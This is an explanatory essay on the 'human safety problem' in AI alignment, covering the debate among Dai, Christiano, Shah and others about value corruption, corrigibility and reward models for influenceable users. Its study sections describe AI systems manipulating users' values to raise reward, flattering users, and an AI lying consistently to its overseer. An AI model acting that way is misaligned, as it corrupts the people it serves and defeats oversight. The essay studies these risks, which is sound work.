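# Is the human safety problem overstated, or outside the scope of AI alignment?

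## What the human safety problem is, and the replies to it

The human safety problem is the possibility that human values and reasoning give bad answers in unfamiliar conditions or under manipulation, even when artificial intelligence (AI) does what people ask of it. Much AI safety work is instead about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, described a simple case in a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). An AI assistant that sincerely tries to help tells its user that, on its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value something he does not value now. It offers to take him through the arguments for and against. Dai left the value as "X", but it might be the complexity of the universe, placed above anyone's happiness. The assistant is honest about what it is doing, but it gives some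 types of moral argument too much weight and others too little. Its effort to make its arguments easy to follow also makes them very convincing. The user asks a string of questions, gets an honest answer to each, notices nothing wrong, and comes away with a mistaken value. Dai added that the same thing could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of strategy.

### People compared with machine-learning systems

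Dai set out the general problem in two short posts in 2018. One of them, a list of three ideas about AI safety, starts from the claim that many of the safety problems of AI systems probably have counterparts in humans. Some plans for safe AI begin with trusted humans and try to show, step by step, that a system stays safe as it becomes more powerful, so long as those humans train it and work alongside it. Dai objected to taking trusted humans as the starting point. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the term, quotes a blunter version, which compares a human to a badly designed AI with an architecture nobody understands and no clear idea of its own ultimate values. On this view, a human counts as safe only through "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

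The comparison rests on two ideas from machine learning. One is distributional shift, a change from the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system to conditions where its behaviour is unknown. Issawiki gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. The human counterpart is a person in a situation that nothing in his experience taught him to handle. Dai's example is a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. The player has to decide whether he may shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if he never means to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai would not trust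 anyone's moral instincts on these questions, because those instincts formed on a very narrow set of cases.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched for because it makes a system give a wrong answer. In the standard demonstration, a researcher takes a photograph that an image-labelling program labels correctly, computes which tiny changes to the pixels would push the program hardest towards a wrong label, and makes those changes. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the program now mislabels it. Unlike distributional shift, which can happen by accident, an adversarial example requires a search. That search need not be hostile, which matters for what Dai says about well-meaning AI.

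Dai wrote that the comparison had changed his view of human failings. He had previously thought of them as something like software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and behave badly in many of the situations around it.

One reader asked Dai how a person's values could be wrong at all if those values are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but he said that a value with a deep philosophical justification seems less arbitrary than one a person holds because a cosmic ray once hit his brain. A value that comes from stretching old instincts over an alien situation seemed to him closer to the second kind. The term "value corruption" avoids part of this difficulty. It means a change in a person's values that the person would reject after informed and unpressured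 reflection, so using it doesn't require first settling whether there are moral truths independent of what people think. It does depend on such reflection going reasonably well, and Dai is not sure of that either.

### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In the other 2018 post, Dai described two problems that he thought the field was neglecting. The first is that AI systems trying to help could unintentionally corrupt human values, and he gave several ways this might happen.

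AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, and their values stop applying or give more or less random answers. A comment quoted on Issawiki suggests one reason to expect this is that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with others of similar power, and often breaks down when one person becomes much more powerful. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary human friendliness would become unfriendly as its power grew, even without manipulation.

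AI could also produce new options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of addiction to video games and social media. Dai conceded that new addictions would appear without AI, but claimed that AI would by default speed up the technologies that create them more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them. Elsewhere he gave a toy example of this kind of imbalance, in which someone in a world without nuclear weapons builds an AI that is extremely good at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. If more than one nation has access to the AI, and it serves whoever uses it, nuclear weapons arrive sooner than they otherwise would, even though everyone would have preferred that nobody develop them.

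Dai's least obvious example is the search for what people like. Suppose a person's reaction to a proposal equals its real worth to them plus some error. If they compare ten proposals, their favourite is probably a good one. If an AI searches ten million for the one they will like most, it selects for error as well as worth, and the winner may rank first mainly because of the error. Nobody intends to deceive the person, but the procedure has the same form as a search for adversarial examples, with the person's sense of what is good replacing the image program. Dai thought that an AI could end up doing this simply by trying to work out what people most want.

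Finally, an argument can be extremely persuasive but wrong, as in the case of the honest assistant. Dai thought explicit reasoning likely has its own adversarial examples in the form of such arguments, and he suggested that cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism might be cases where humans have already exploited these weaknesses in each other. He also suggested that many ineffective charities might work as adversarial examples against the part of the brain that judges how much good one is doing.

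Dai's second problem is the deliberate manipulation of people's values. He expected a world with many AI systems, some aligned with nobody and others with particular owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values in his own favour, even where the others lose more than he gains. Dai expected attack to be easier than defence, and thought the contest would favour people with simple values. Someone who believes he has nothing left to learn about morality can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. Someone who is unsure of his values and wants to keep learning from others cannot do this.

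In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano under Armstrong's post, Dai said he wanted an AI that is as competent in morality and philosophy as it is in science, technology and persuasion, or preferably more so. He did not ask for one that makes moral error impossible. He also saw AI as an opportunity to make humans safer, for instance by helping them reflect. More speculatively, he suggested having an AI ultimately answer to idealised humans, something like computer emulations of human brains that live together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, protected from sudden changes of circumstances and outside manipulators. Running such emulations would take too much computing power, so the AI would begin by learning from actual people, and would stop depending on them once it could work out for itself what the idealised ones would conclude.

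### Alignment, corrigibility and manipulation

The human safety problem is easy to confuse with an AI's failure to do what people want, but the usual definitions separate the two. An AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. This definition comes from Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), and he repeated it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where his stock example of a misaligned system was one that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what the operator wants. He says that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors, and he leaves most of the work of fixing them outside his definition, partly because he considers it much less urgent. The honest assistant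 with the bad moral argument is therefore intent aligned.

The honest assistant is arguably also corrigible, meaning disposed to help people correct it and stay in control of it. Armstrong illustrates corrigibility with a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews and asks for the family photo albums. The billionaire will not have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would bring a representative selection instead. The honest assistant announces its purpose, answers questions, and leaves the decision to the user, so it does nothing comparable to stacking the albums.

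Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is narrower, covering only influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Stacking the albums is manipulation. But suppose the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Whatever the valet chooses to explain will shape what his employer values, and it is hard to say which explanation would be neutral. Armstrong concludes that an AI could corrupt people's values without doing anything that most people would recognise as manipulation. Designers could teach it to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse, but this would achieve little if it could bring anyone to the same values through an hour of pleasant conversation.

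"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a view of the field in which researchers judge every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems on its merits, without arbitrary boundaries between topics. Someone can accept that the human safety problem is outside alignment, as Christiano defines it, and still count it as part of AI safety.

### Two kinds of reply

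Dai is still worried about the problem. In November 2025 he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had spent years trying to make clear to himself and others. Its human-AI safety section still includes distributional shift, the corrupting effect of power, and intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI. It also includes the idea that human morality is often a product of status games that amplify random parts of what people value. Dai now allows that power granted by AI might either corrupt people's values or reveal what those values were all along. He admitted to some hopelessness about ever getting all the problems on his list across to the people who need to understand them.

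There are two kinds of reply to Dai's worry. The first is that the problem is smaller than he claims. One argument for this is that human judgement is sounder than the comparison with machine-learning systems suggests, because people can reason explicitly and can often tell when a situation is beyond their competence. Another is that societies correct their own values, so an error in one person or generation need not last. People may also be able to learn to resist manipulation, through training or forewarning (being told before an exchange that someone may try to persuade them).

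Other people accept that the problem is real but think someone else should solve it. They may say that it falls outside alignment, which concerns what an AI is trying to do, and that researchers in other fields should work on it. They may say that it can wait, because later people with aligned AI to help them will be better placed to solve it. Or they may say that flawed judgement is a political problem, which societies should handle as they always have, by deciding who holds power and who can check it.

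These positions are compatible, and Christiano held more than one of them in the exchange under Armstrong's post. He agreed with Dai that corrigibility leaves open questions about how to protect people from changes in their values that AI might cause, but he treated these questions as separate work with a significantly lower priority. He also doubted the size of the danger. He suggested that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion may already have changed people's values in ways they never endorsed, and by more than AI will.

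## The reply that it is not part of alignment

Christiano defines alignment by an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. He compares the AI to a human assistant trying his hardest to do what his employer wants. Learning more about his employer would make him a better assistant, but no more aligned. Under this definition, working out what is actually right is a separate task from alignment.

The assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator wants them is still trying to do what the operator wants, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this the "de dicto" sense. The assistant fails in the "de re" sense, because the operator does not want the particular thing it is trying to do, which is buy apples. Christiano's definition uses the de dicto sense, though he added that a broader definition would also be defensible.

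Christiano's main complaint about broad definitions is that they include problems that would exist without AI. Dai preferred a definition from the reference website Arbital, which he believed was written by someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano asked whether this included making AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. If it did, the definition would no longer distinguish alignment from general ability. He compared this to using "alignment" for physics problems that people would face even without AI. Human values have always changed under the pressure of new technology, competition and the death of each generation. Christiano therefore saw the corruption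 of values as one of many problems that AI affects, and not really a problem about AI.

Besides thinking these extra problems less urgent, he expected them to need quite different techniques.

### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended Christiano's definition by comparing two ways of dividing up the work. In the older way, researchers first specify the behaviour they want, usually as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), and then build a machine that maximises that score. Shah called these two steps definition and optimisation. Christiano's definition suggests dividing the work into motivation and competence instead. Researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what people want, and then make it capable enough to succeed.

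Shah preferred this division mainly because he thought the motivation part contained most of the danger. A well-motivated AI will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction, although it could still do so by building a badly motivated successor. People also show that good motivation is possible, since one person can sincerely try to help another, whereas nobody can fully write down another person's goals or calculate the best action for them. Small errors should also do less damage, because a slightly incompetent helper will probably cause only small problems, while a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function will tend to find and exploit the errors. Shah admitted that the division was informal and that few people had worked with it.

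Dai agreed that dividing motivation from competence could be useful, but objected that it put the problems he cared about under competence. These were helping people understand their values and defending those values against other AI systems. An AI could have excellent motives and still be hopeless at philosophy. Dai didn't think the division separated urgent problems from less urgent ones.

Shah had a further argument for leaving these problems out of technical work on AI. Suppose designers want to build in protection against the corruption of values. If the operator would want it after reflection, an AI that is trying to do what the operator wants will provide it, so getting the motivation right is enough. If the operator wouldn't want it, it is hard to see where the AI would learn what to do, or why the operator would use such a system at all.

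This argument is weakest when the operator wants protection, because his AI may be willing but unable to protect him. Dai imagined a user asking whether access to a technology is likely to corrupt him, or whether a moral argument is good or just extremely persuasive manipulation. An AI that sincerely tried to help but had poor philosophical judgement would give bad answers. Dai therefore wanted research on making AI at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones, perhaps by finding better ways for it to learn from human philosophers. This is work on the design of AI that goes beyond giving it good motives.

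The distinction between motivation and competence is also less clear than it looks. Dai described a system that combines an imitation of a well-meaning human with a superintelligent machine that answers the imitation's questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the machine working towards something destructive. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the result. Dai replied that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Christiano said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions, and Shah came to roughly the same view. So bad human judgement can make a system misaligned, even on the narrow definition.

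### Dai's test, and what each side conceded

Dai proposed counting a problem as part of alignment only if AI greatly worsens it, or if some element of AI design may be the best way to solve or ease it. He did not want the term to cover everything that affects how the future goes. New addictions meet the first condition if, as Dai expected, AI multiplies them faster than people learn to handle them.

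This is a fair answer to the claim that value corruption isn't really about AI. But it is a loose way to define the field, because AI might also greatly worsen unemployment or political surveillance, and few people would call those alignment problems. Shah thought that technological progress in general causes human safety problems and AI only makes them worse, and he saw this as a weak reason to expect solutions from outside AI. Dai couldn't see why it was a reason at all. He added that AI developers have some moral responsibility for problems they make worse, and Shah agreed.

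Christiano made a larger concession, saying that it was bad to use a definition to imply that research deserves more or less priority. He said he shouldn't have objected to the broader definition on the grounds that the problems it adds are less urgent and need different techniques. He wanted to keep the problems separate so that people could compare their importance openly. Later in the exchange he considered softening the post but decided that the wording was basically what he had meant, and the sentence about urgency is still there.

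Christiano and Dai also nearly agreed on terminology. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad subject and "AI alignment" for the narrow one. Dai said that, leaving history aside, this seemed best to him, and that he would accept it if everyone switched. He worried that readers could be misled in the meantime. Someone who had learned from MIRI that an aligned AI "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and then heard that a respected researcher is optimistic about alignment, would think the broader problem was easier than the researcher believes.

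Dai had misunderstood Christiano's definition of alignment, and this mattered more than the label. Dai raised the case of an operator who is wrong about his own values and wants something harmful, and he assumed that Christiano would call an AI aligned if it simply went along. Christiano answered that by "what H wants", where H is the operator, he meant an idealised want that is hard to define, not whatever H wants at the moment. His original post also says that clarifying the phrase is part of the alignment problem. The narrow definition is therefore wider than it first appears. If an AI could tell that its operator would reject a request on reflection, but carried it out anyway to please him, it would not be trying to do what he wants in Christiano's sense. The honest assistant from Dai's comment still counts as aligned, but only because it doesn't know that its moral argument is bad.

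### The trainer and the user

Christiano later distinguished between an AI's trainers and its users, which puts part of the human safety problem inside alignment by his own definition. The distinction came up in a discussion of iterated distillation and amplification, his proposed training method. In this method, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the current AI, a new AI learns to do what the whole team did, and the process repeats with the new AI as the helper. Trainers show the AI how to reason helpfully, because nobody understands helpful reasoning well enough to program it directly. Users are the people the finished AI serves. Christiano usually pictures the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website.

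Christiano wrote that making the trainers safe is necessary for solving intent alignment. If trainers are confused, or if strange questions push them into bad judgements, the AI may learn something other than how to help. He expected to deal with this partly by training the trainers and partly by arranging their work so that their remaining weaknesses do little harm, since he thought most of those weaknesses would never go away.

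Christiano called users "something else altogether". Developers can't replace them with carefully trained supervisors, because the AI is meant to help these particular people get what they want. He suggested several things that might help users. Researchers could study how to deliberate well and what kinds of pressure corrupt people's values. Engineers could try to make AI better at helping people work out what they really want, so that this ability keeps up with its ability to manipulate them. Institutions and policies could also change, and he thought the default settings of potentially manipulative products could make a huge difference to people who have no strong views about how their preferences change. He also mentioned giving very wise people more influence. He expected AI to do much more of this work than humans in the long run, but thought a lot of damage could happen first.

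At least one item on this list, building AI that helps people clarify what they want, is plainly a matter of AI design. It passes Dai's test even though Christiano puts it outside intent alignment.

Dai also questioned whether the roles of overseer and user separate cleanly. In Christiano's earlier writing on corrigibility, one person filled both. Christiano had argued that an AI with a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, and so would help to correct itself. This creates a basin of attraction, a range of imperfect starting points from which correction still leads to the right end point. Dai asked whether the argument still worked when the overseer was a company's engineer and the user was a customer. Christiano said that the engineer would train the system to work out what an agent should do to be corrigible to that customer,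 and that the result would probably be imperfect because the engineers' motives are imperfect. Dai replied that a company would not let customers modify its AI or shut it down, which was what corrigibility had originally meant. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" was a better description.

Shah hoped that careful training could free the people supervising AI systems from human safety problems, which would make the technical problem much easier. Dai doubted that any training could make people immune to deliberate manipulation of their values. He also pointed out that these supervisors would decide which technologies everyone else was ready for, and that such power might corrupt them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but was not sure it ruled out the plan.

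### One agent and one user

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI company DeepMind, draws the boundary differently. It asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions. The user gives feedback on what the agent does, a program called a reward model learns from that feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent learns to earn high scores from the reward model. The plan assumes that a machine can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

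Leike and colleagues set aside what they called the preference payload, which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different people's preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They acknowledged that these questions were obviously important but limited themselves to aligning a single agent to a single user, which seemed to them the hardest technical part of alignment. When Dai asked about users who become unsafe outside familiar conditions, one of the researchers replied that this problem was also important and that DeepMind was thinking about it, but that it was outside the paper's scope.

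Dai objected that human safety problems arise even with one agent and one user, so restricting the subject to that case doesn't get rid of them. He asked the reader to replace the human user with an AI that has learned only part of a utility function. Its scores are reasonable in a narrow range of familiar situations. Elsewhere, it sometimes answers "I don't know" and sometimes gives an effectively random score. Another agent tries to help this user by finding the option that the user scores highest.

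Suppose the helper considers a thousand options, of which ten are familiar to the user. Of the other 990, the user answers "I don't know" to 500 and gives random scores to 490. Suppose also that the random scores have the same distribution as the sensible ones. Each of the 500 scored options is then equally likely to have the highest score, so a helper that picks the highest will choose an option with a meaningless score 98 per cent of the time. Avoiding every "I don't know" doesn't prevent this, because the random scores look just like the sensible ones. Asking the user to confirm the choice doesn't help either, because the same faulty function produces the confirmation.

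On a simple definition, the helper is aligned because it did exactly what the user's function recommended. Dai thought many people would find that unacceptable. He concluded that nobody can properly define "aligning a single agent to a single user" without saying how the user is unsafe and what the agent should do about it.

The example is a bigger problem for the DeepMind definition than for Christiano's. Leike and colleagues define a solution as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that produces behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions, and their method learns those intentions from the user's own judgements. If the judgements are random, so is what the agent learns. Their agenda also has the same person act as trainer and user, so even on Christiano's account that person's weaknesses belong inside alignment. Christiano can say that a helper which knows the scores are random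 and maximises them anyway is not really trying to do what the user wants, while a helper which doesn't know has made an honest mistake. That is consistent, but someone still has to find out where the user's judgement stops being reliable.

Dai could accept a version of the narrow approach in which researchers try to align an AI with a user they assume to be safe. They don't yet know how to do even that, and solving this easier problem might give them tools for the full one. He asked only that they explain this reasoning and state what would remain unsolved if they succeeded.

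### When the AI can change what people want

Dai's imaginary user has a fixed function that is unreliable in places. A harder case is a user whose preferences change, partly because of what the AI does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her later one.

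To study such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. The ordinary model has states, actions, a rule for how an action *a* in state *s* leads to a next state *s′*, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The extended model adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The reward becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. The rule that determines the next state now also determines the next θ, so the AI's actions can change the person who is scoring them.

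If some policy is best according to every set of preferences θ that the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. If there is none, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Their example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob in his natural state gives exposure a score of −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives further exposure +100. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, because the first wants the AI never to show him such material and the second wants it always to do so.

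They then compare eight ways of saying what an aligned AI should maximise. Each amounts to a choice about whose evaluations count.

| Definition | Whose evaluations count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each moment | The AI can gain by making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Objections from his earlier selves count for nothing |
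| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | The AI resists later changes of mind and can make him miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that path, and may still push him off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | His self at each moment, provided the AI leaves his natural development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only choice left |
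| Myopic reward | His present self, with the AI looking one step ahead | Quick manipulation can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push him away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

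Bob's case shows how the first of these fails. Under real-time reward, the AI loses 100 points for the first exposure, because natural Bob is the judge. It gains 100 for the second, because converted Bob is now the judge, and by the third it is ahead. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Final reward is worse, since manipulation is rewarded even in a single step, because the Bob who judges the conversion is the one the AI has just converted.

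Counting only the person's initial evaluations can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, even though it looks safer because the AI gains nothing by changing how the person judges outcomes. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy, but who isn't pursuing it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, although as a poet he dislikes the life and scores it −10 at every step.

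These definitions roughly match methods in use. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks resemble real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which resembles final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter users. The DeepMind proposal can amount to initial reward if the reward model learns a user's preferences once and then stays fixed.

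Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. Planning further ahead gives it more time to influence people and more time to collect reward from having done so. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the AI can move a person permanently from one reward function to another. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI maximising real-time reward will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. Planning only one step ahead causes other failures. For example, clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust later, and only an AI that plans further ahead will take that loss into account.

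Their own proposal, ParetoUD, would allow an AI to influence a person only when the influence is "unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. The AI then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats for one self without being worse for another. This would permit some teaching and therapy, but in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

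### Whether this defeats the narrow definition

All eight definitions tell the AI what to maximise, and Shah had already argued against building AI that way. Someone who shares his view could take the failures as further evidence that researchers should work on motivation instead. Carroll and colleagues note that the model leaves out selves a person aspires to but can't reach, and that it can't directly express a person's wishes about how his own preferences should change. Those wishes are a large part of what Christiano means by an idealised want. The examples are deliberately simple because each only has to show that a definition can fail.

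Even so, an assistant that maximises nothing and is only trying to help Alice still has to decide whether to order the fast food. It can't simply do what Alice wants, because her two requests conflict and its own behaviour may have helped to change her mind. Idealising her wants means giving some version of Alice authority over the others, and privileged reward requires the same choice. The model assumes the AI already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so the difficulty is not just a lack of information about Alice.

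This limits Christiano's definition but doesn't defeat it. The definition is about motives, and an AI can try to serve someone whose wants are partly indeterminate, as people do for their friends. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that humans help each other acceptably without any theory of changing selves. But Christiano counts clarifying "what H wants" as part of alignment, and for an AI that can change H, that task includes deciding which changes to H are legitimate. So he can't place the AI's influence on its own operator wholly outside alignment. His definition does leave out cases where an operator uses an aligned AI to manipulate somebody else. In Dai's example, an AI aligned with Alice helps her manipulate Bob, and its alignment with her does not protect him.

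### The words and the priorities

More recent work on the broad side emphasizes institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning individual AI systems with their operators' or users' intentions cannot guarantee good results for society. It calls for researchers to jointly align AI and institutions with what people value. In one example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market. The recommender may do exactly what its operator intends while the user loses hours to compulsive scrolling.

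Edelman and colleagues also want ways of representing values that would let a system distinguish changes of mind a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. A ranking of preferences can't do this because it records what someone chose but not why. They admit that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Christiano could accept nearly all of this. He never claimed that intent alignment would be enough for a good future, so evidence that it isn't enough doesn't count against his definition. Edelman and colleagues even share his concern about broad labels, warning that "sociotechnical alignment", the usual name for work that includes social factors, risks becoming an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. People who take the pragmatic view in *What Is AI Safety?* have even less reason to argue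 over the name, since they judge work by whether it reduces harm.

The name can still affect how large people think the danger is, as Dai's dispute over the term "AI risk" shows. Shah had published a newsletter whose title suggested that AI risk might be solved without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Dai objected that the arguments covered only some forms of AI risk. Shah replied that most listeners take the phrase to mean an AI that accidentally ends up pursuing goals other than ours, but added that he was also optimistic about the philosophical problems. Matthew Barnett, another participant, said that "AI risk" was short for accidental, technical AI risk. He feared that a wider meaning would turn it into a buzzword, lead outsiders to think all work on AI risk was equally worthwhile, and make machine-learning researchers trust the field less.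 In his experience, calling a problem technical also discouraged people from forming strong opinions before they knew much about it.

Dai answered that Luke Muehlhauser, in an early and considered use of the phrase, had meant the risk of extinction caused by AI, whatever the mechanism. He also gave a case that doesn't fit Barnett's categories well, in which people might believe a wrong but convincing moral argument produced by an AI and then order their AI systems to do terrible things. The cause would be partly technical, partly philosophical and partly human. Barnett said that Dai had mostly convinced him, chiefly on the history, but he was still uneasy about how others would use the wider term.

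The definition of alignment doesn't settle how many people should work on the problem, and Christiano and Dai were closer on that question than their argument over definitions suggests. Christiano guessed that work on how values change was about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment, and he was happy to have ten people on motivation for each one on value drift. Dai thought the two risks were comparable in size. He counted about twenty full-time researchers working mostly on motivation at the time and none on value corruption, where Christiano's ratio implied there should have been two.

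## The reply that it can be left to later people and aligned AI

Someone can accept that the human safety problem is real and still think that nobody has to solve it yet. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Researchers today would then only have to get the AI's motivation right, and later people with more time and much better tools could solve the rest of the problem.

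### The case for waiting

Shah expected people to give an AI more freedom gradually and to answer its questions very cautiously, so that anything with large effects would need long deliberation first. He shared Christiano's hunch that people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time and make progress. Their AI would defer to them in the meantime. It might raise arguments they hadn't considered, but only ones it believed were likely true.

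Christiano divided the work into two tasks. He thought figuring out how to deliberate well was fairly easy to postpone, because nobody needs the answer until deliberation starts. Helping people avoid errors while they deliberate may be more urgent.

Christiano put alignment ahead of both because of a rough calculation. He gave a more than one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 years of subjective time, and guessed that alignment failures would then destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. That is a loss of roughly 7 per cent over 20 years, or about 0.3 per cent a year, and he thought alignment looked reasonably tractable. He arrived at his tenfold discount for work on value drift by comparing it with this figure. He said the case was entirely quantitative and that he knew of no simple argument for it. Dai put the risks from corrupted values and from badly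 motivated AI above 20 per cent each, if superhuman AI arrives in that time, and he wasn't sure how to argue for his numbers either.

Christiano also had a personal reason not to work on values himself. He was one of the main people developing a particular approach to alignment and had built up intuitions about it that were hard to pass on, so he expected to achieve more there. He said he would gladly fund others to work on values. This is a sensible way for one person to choose a job, but Dai pointed out that the same reasoning could apply to almost everyone qualified to work on the problem, in which case nobody would work on it.

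One participant in a more recent discussion agreed with Dai that the philosophical problems are very important, but thought they were very hard to make progress on now and was more optimistic about waiting for smart AI to help. This participant expected that an aligned AI would probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

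The main argument for trusting such an assistant is the basin of attraction, which Christiano set out in *Corrigibility* (2017). Most agents, he argued, prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an AI starts with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably keep the distortion or add to it. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even though it doesn't yet know exactly what those are. Each generation of AI should therefore continue to correct the errors, and designers only have to make the first one corrigible enough.

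Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam. He admitted that this was a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would still make it go wrong, and the designer has to make those changes unlikely. He also granted that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, it may not learn it reliably, and that corrigibility does not protect against this.

In the comments under Armstrong's post on the limits of corrigibility, Christiano described how the correction might work in conversation. Suppose he asks his AI what it is trying to achieve, and it answers that it is trying to get him to believe X. He replies that it has misunderstood him and that he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and it changes its behaviour. The AI could lie instead, but he would probably notice inconsistencies if he kept asking related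 questions. To avoid that, it would need an elaborate set of consistent lies, which is a much more blatant failure and easier to distinguish from honest help.

Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. An AI in the position of his valet could truthfully say that it was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Dai's honest assistant is an even harder case for Christiano's test, because it has announced what it is doing and the user has agreed, leaving the user no misunderstanding to correct.

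### When the user moves too

Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should follow the user as he was at the start or as he is now. Christiano said definitely the current user, because otherwise there is no basin of attraction. Dai replied that the basin then moves, and the AI can influence where it goes. Small errors in the AI's understanding of how the user wants his values to develop could compound.

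A toy model with arbitrary numbers shows how this could happen. In the model, the values of the user and the AI are points on a line. The user starts at 0, the position he would endorse after careful reflection. The AI starts at 1 because it has misjudged him. In each round, the AI closes half of the gap between them because it is corrigible. The user moves a tenth of the gap towards the AI because he talks to it every day and picks up some of its mistakes.

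| Round | AI | User | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.162 | 0.026 |
| Limit | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 |

The gap falls by 60 per cent each round, so the user moves a total of 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …), which is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. The AI has converged on its user, as Christiano's argument predicts, and any test of whether the two agree will find that they do. But nothing pulls them back to 0, because each follows only the other. If a new AI starts one unit away from the user in the same direction, he will move another 0.17. After six such AI systems, he will have moved a full unit. If their errors were instead in random directions, his movements would partly cancel out.

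The drift disappears if the user never moves, because the AI then moves all the way to 0. It also disappears if something other than the AI pulls the user back, such as old friends, books or his own second thoughts. If he recovers a twentieth of his distance from 0 in each round, on top of his movement towards the AI, both eventually return to 0, although in later rounds the error takes about seventeen rounds to halve.

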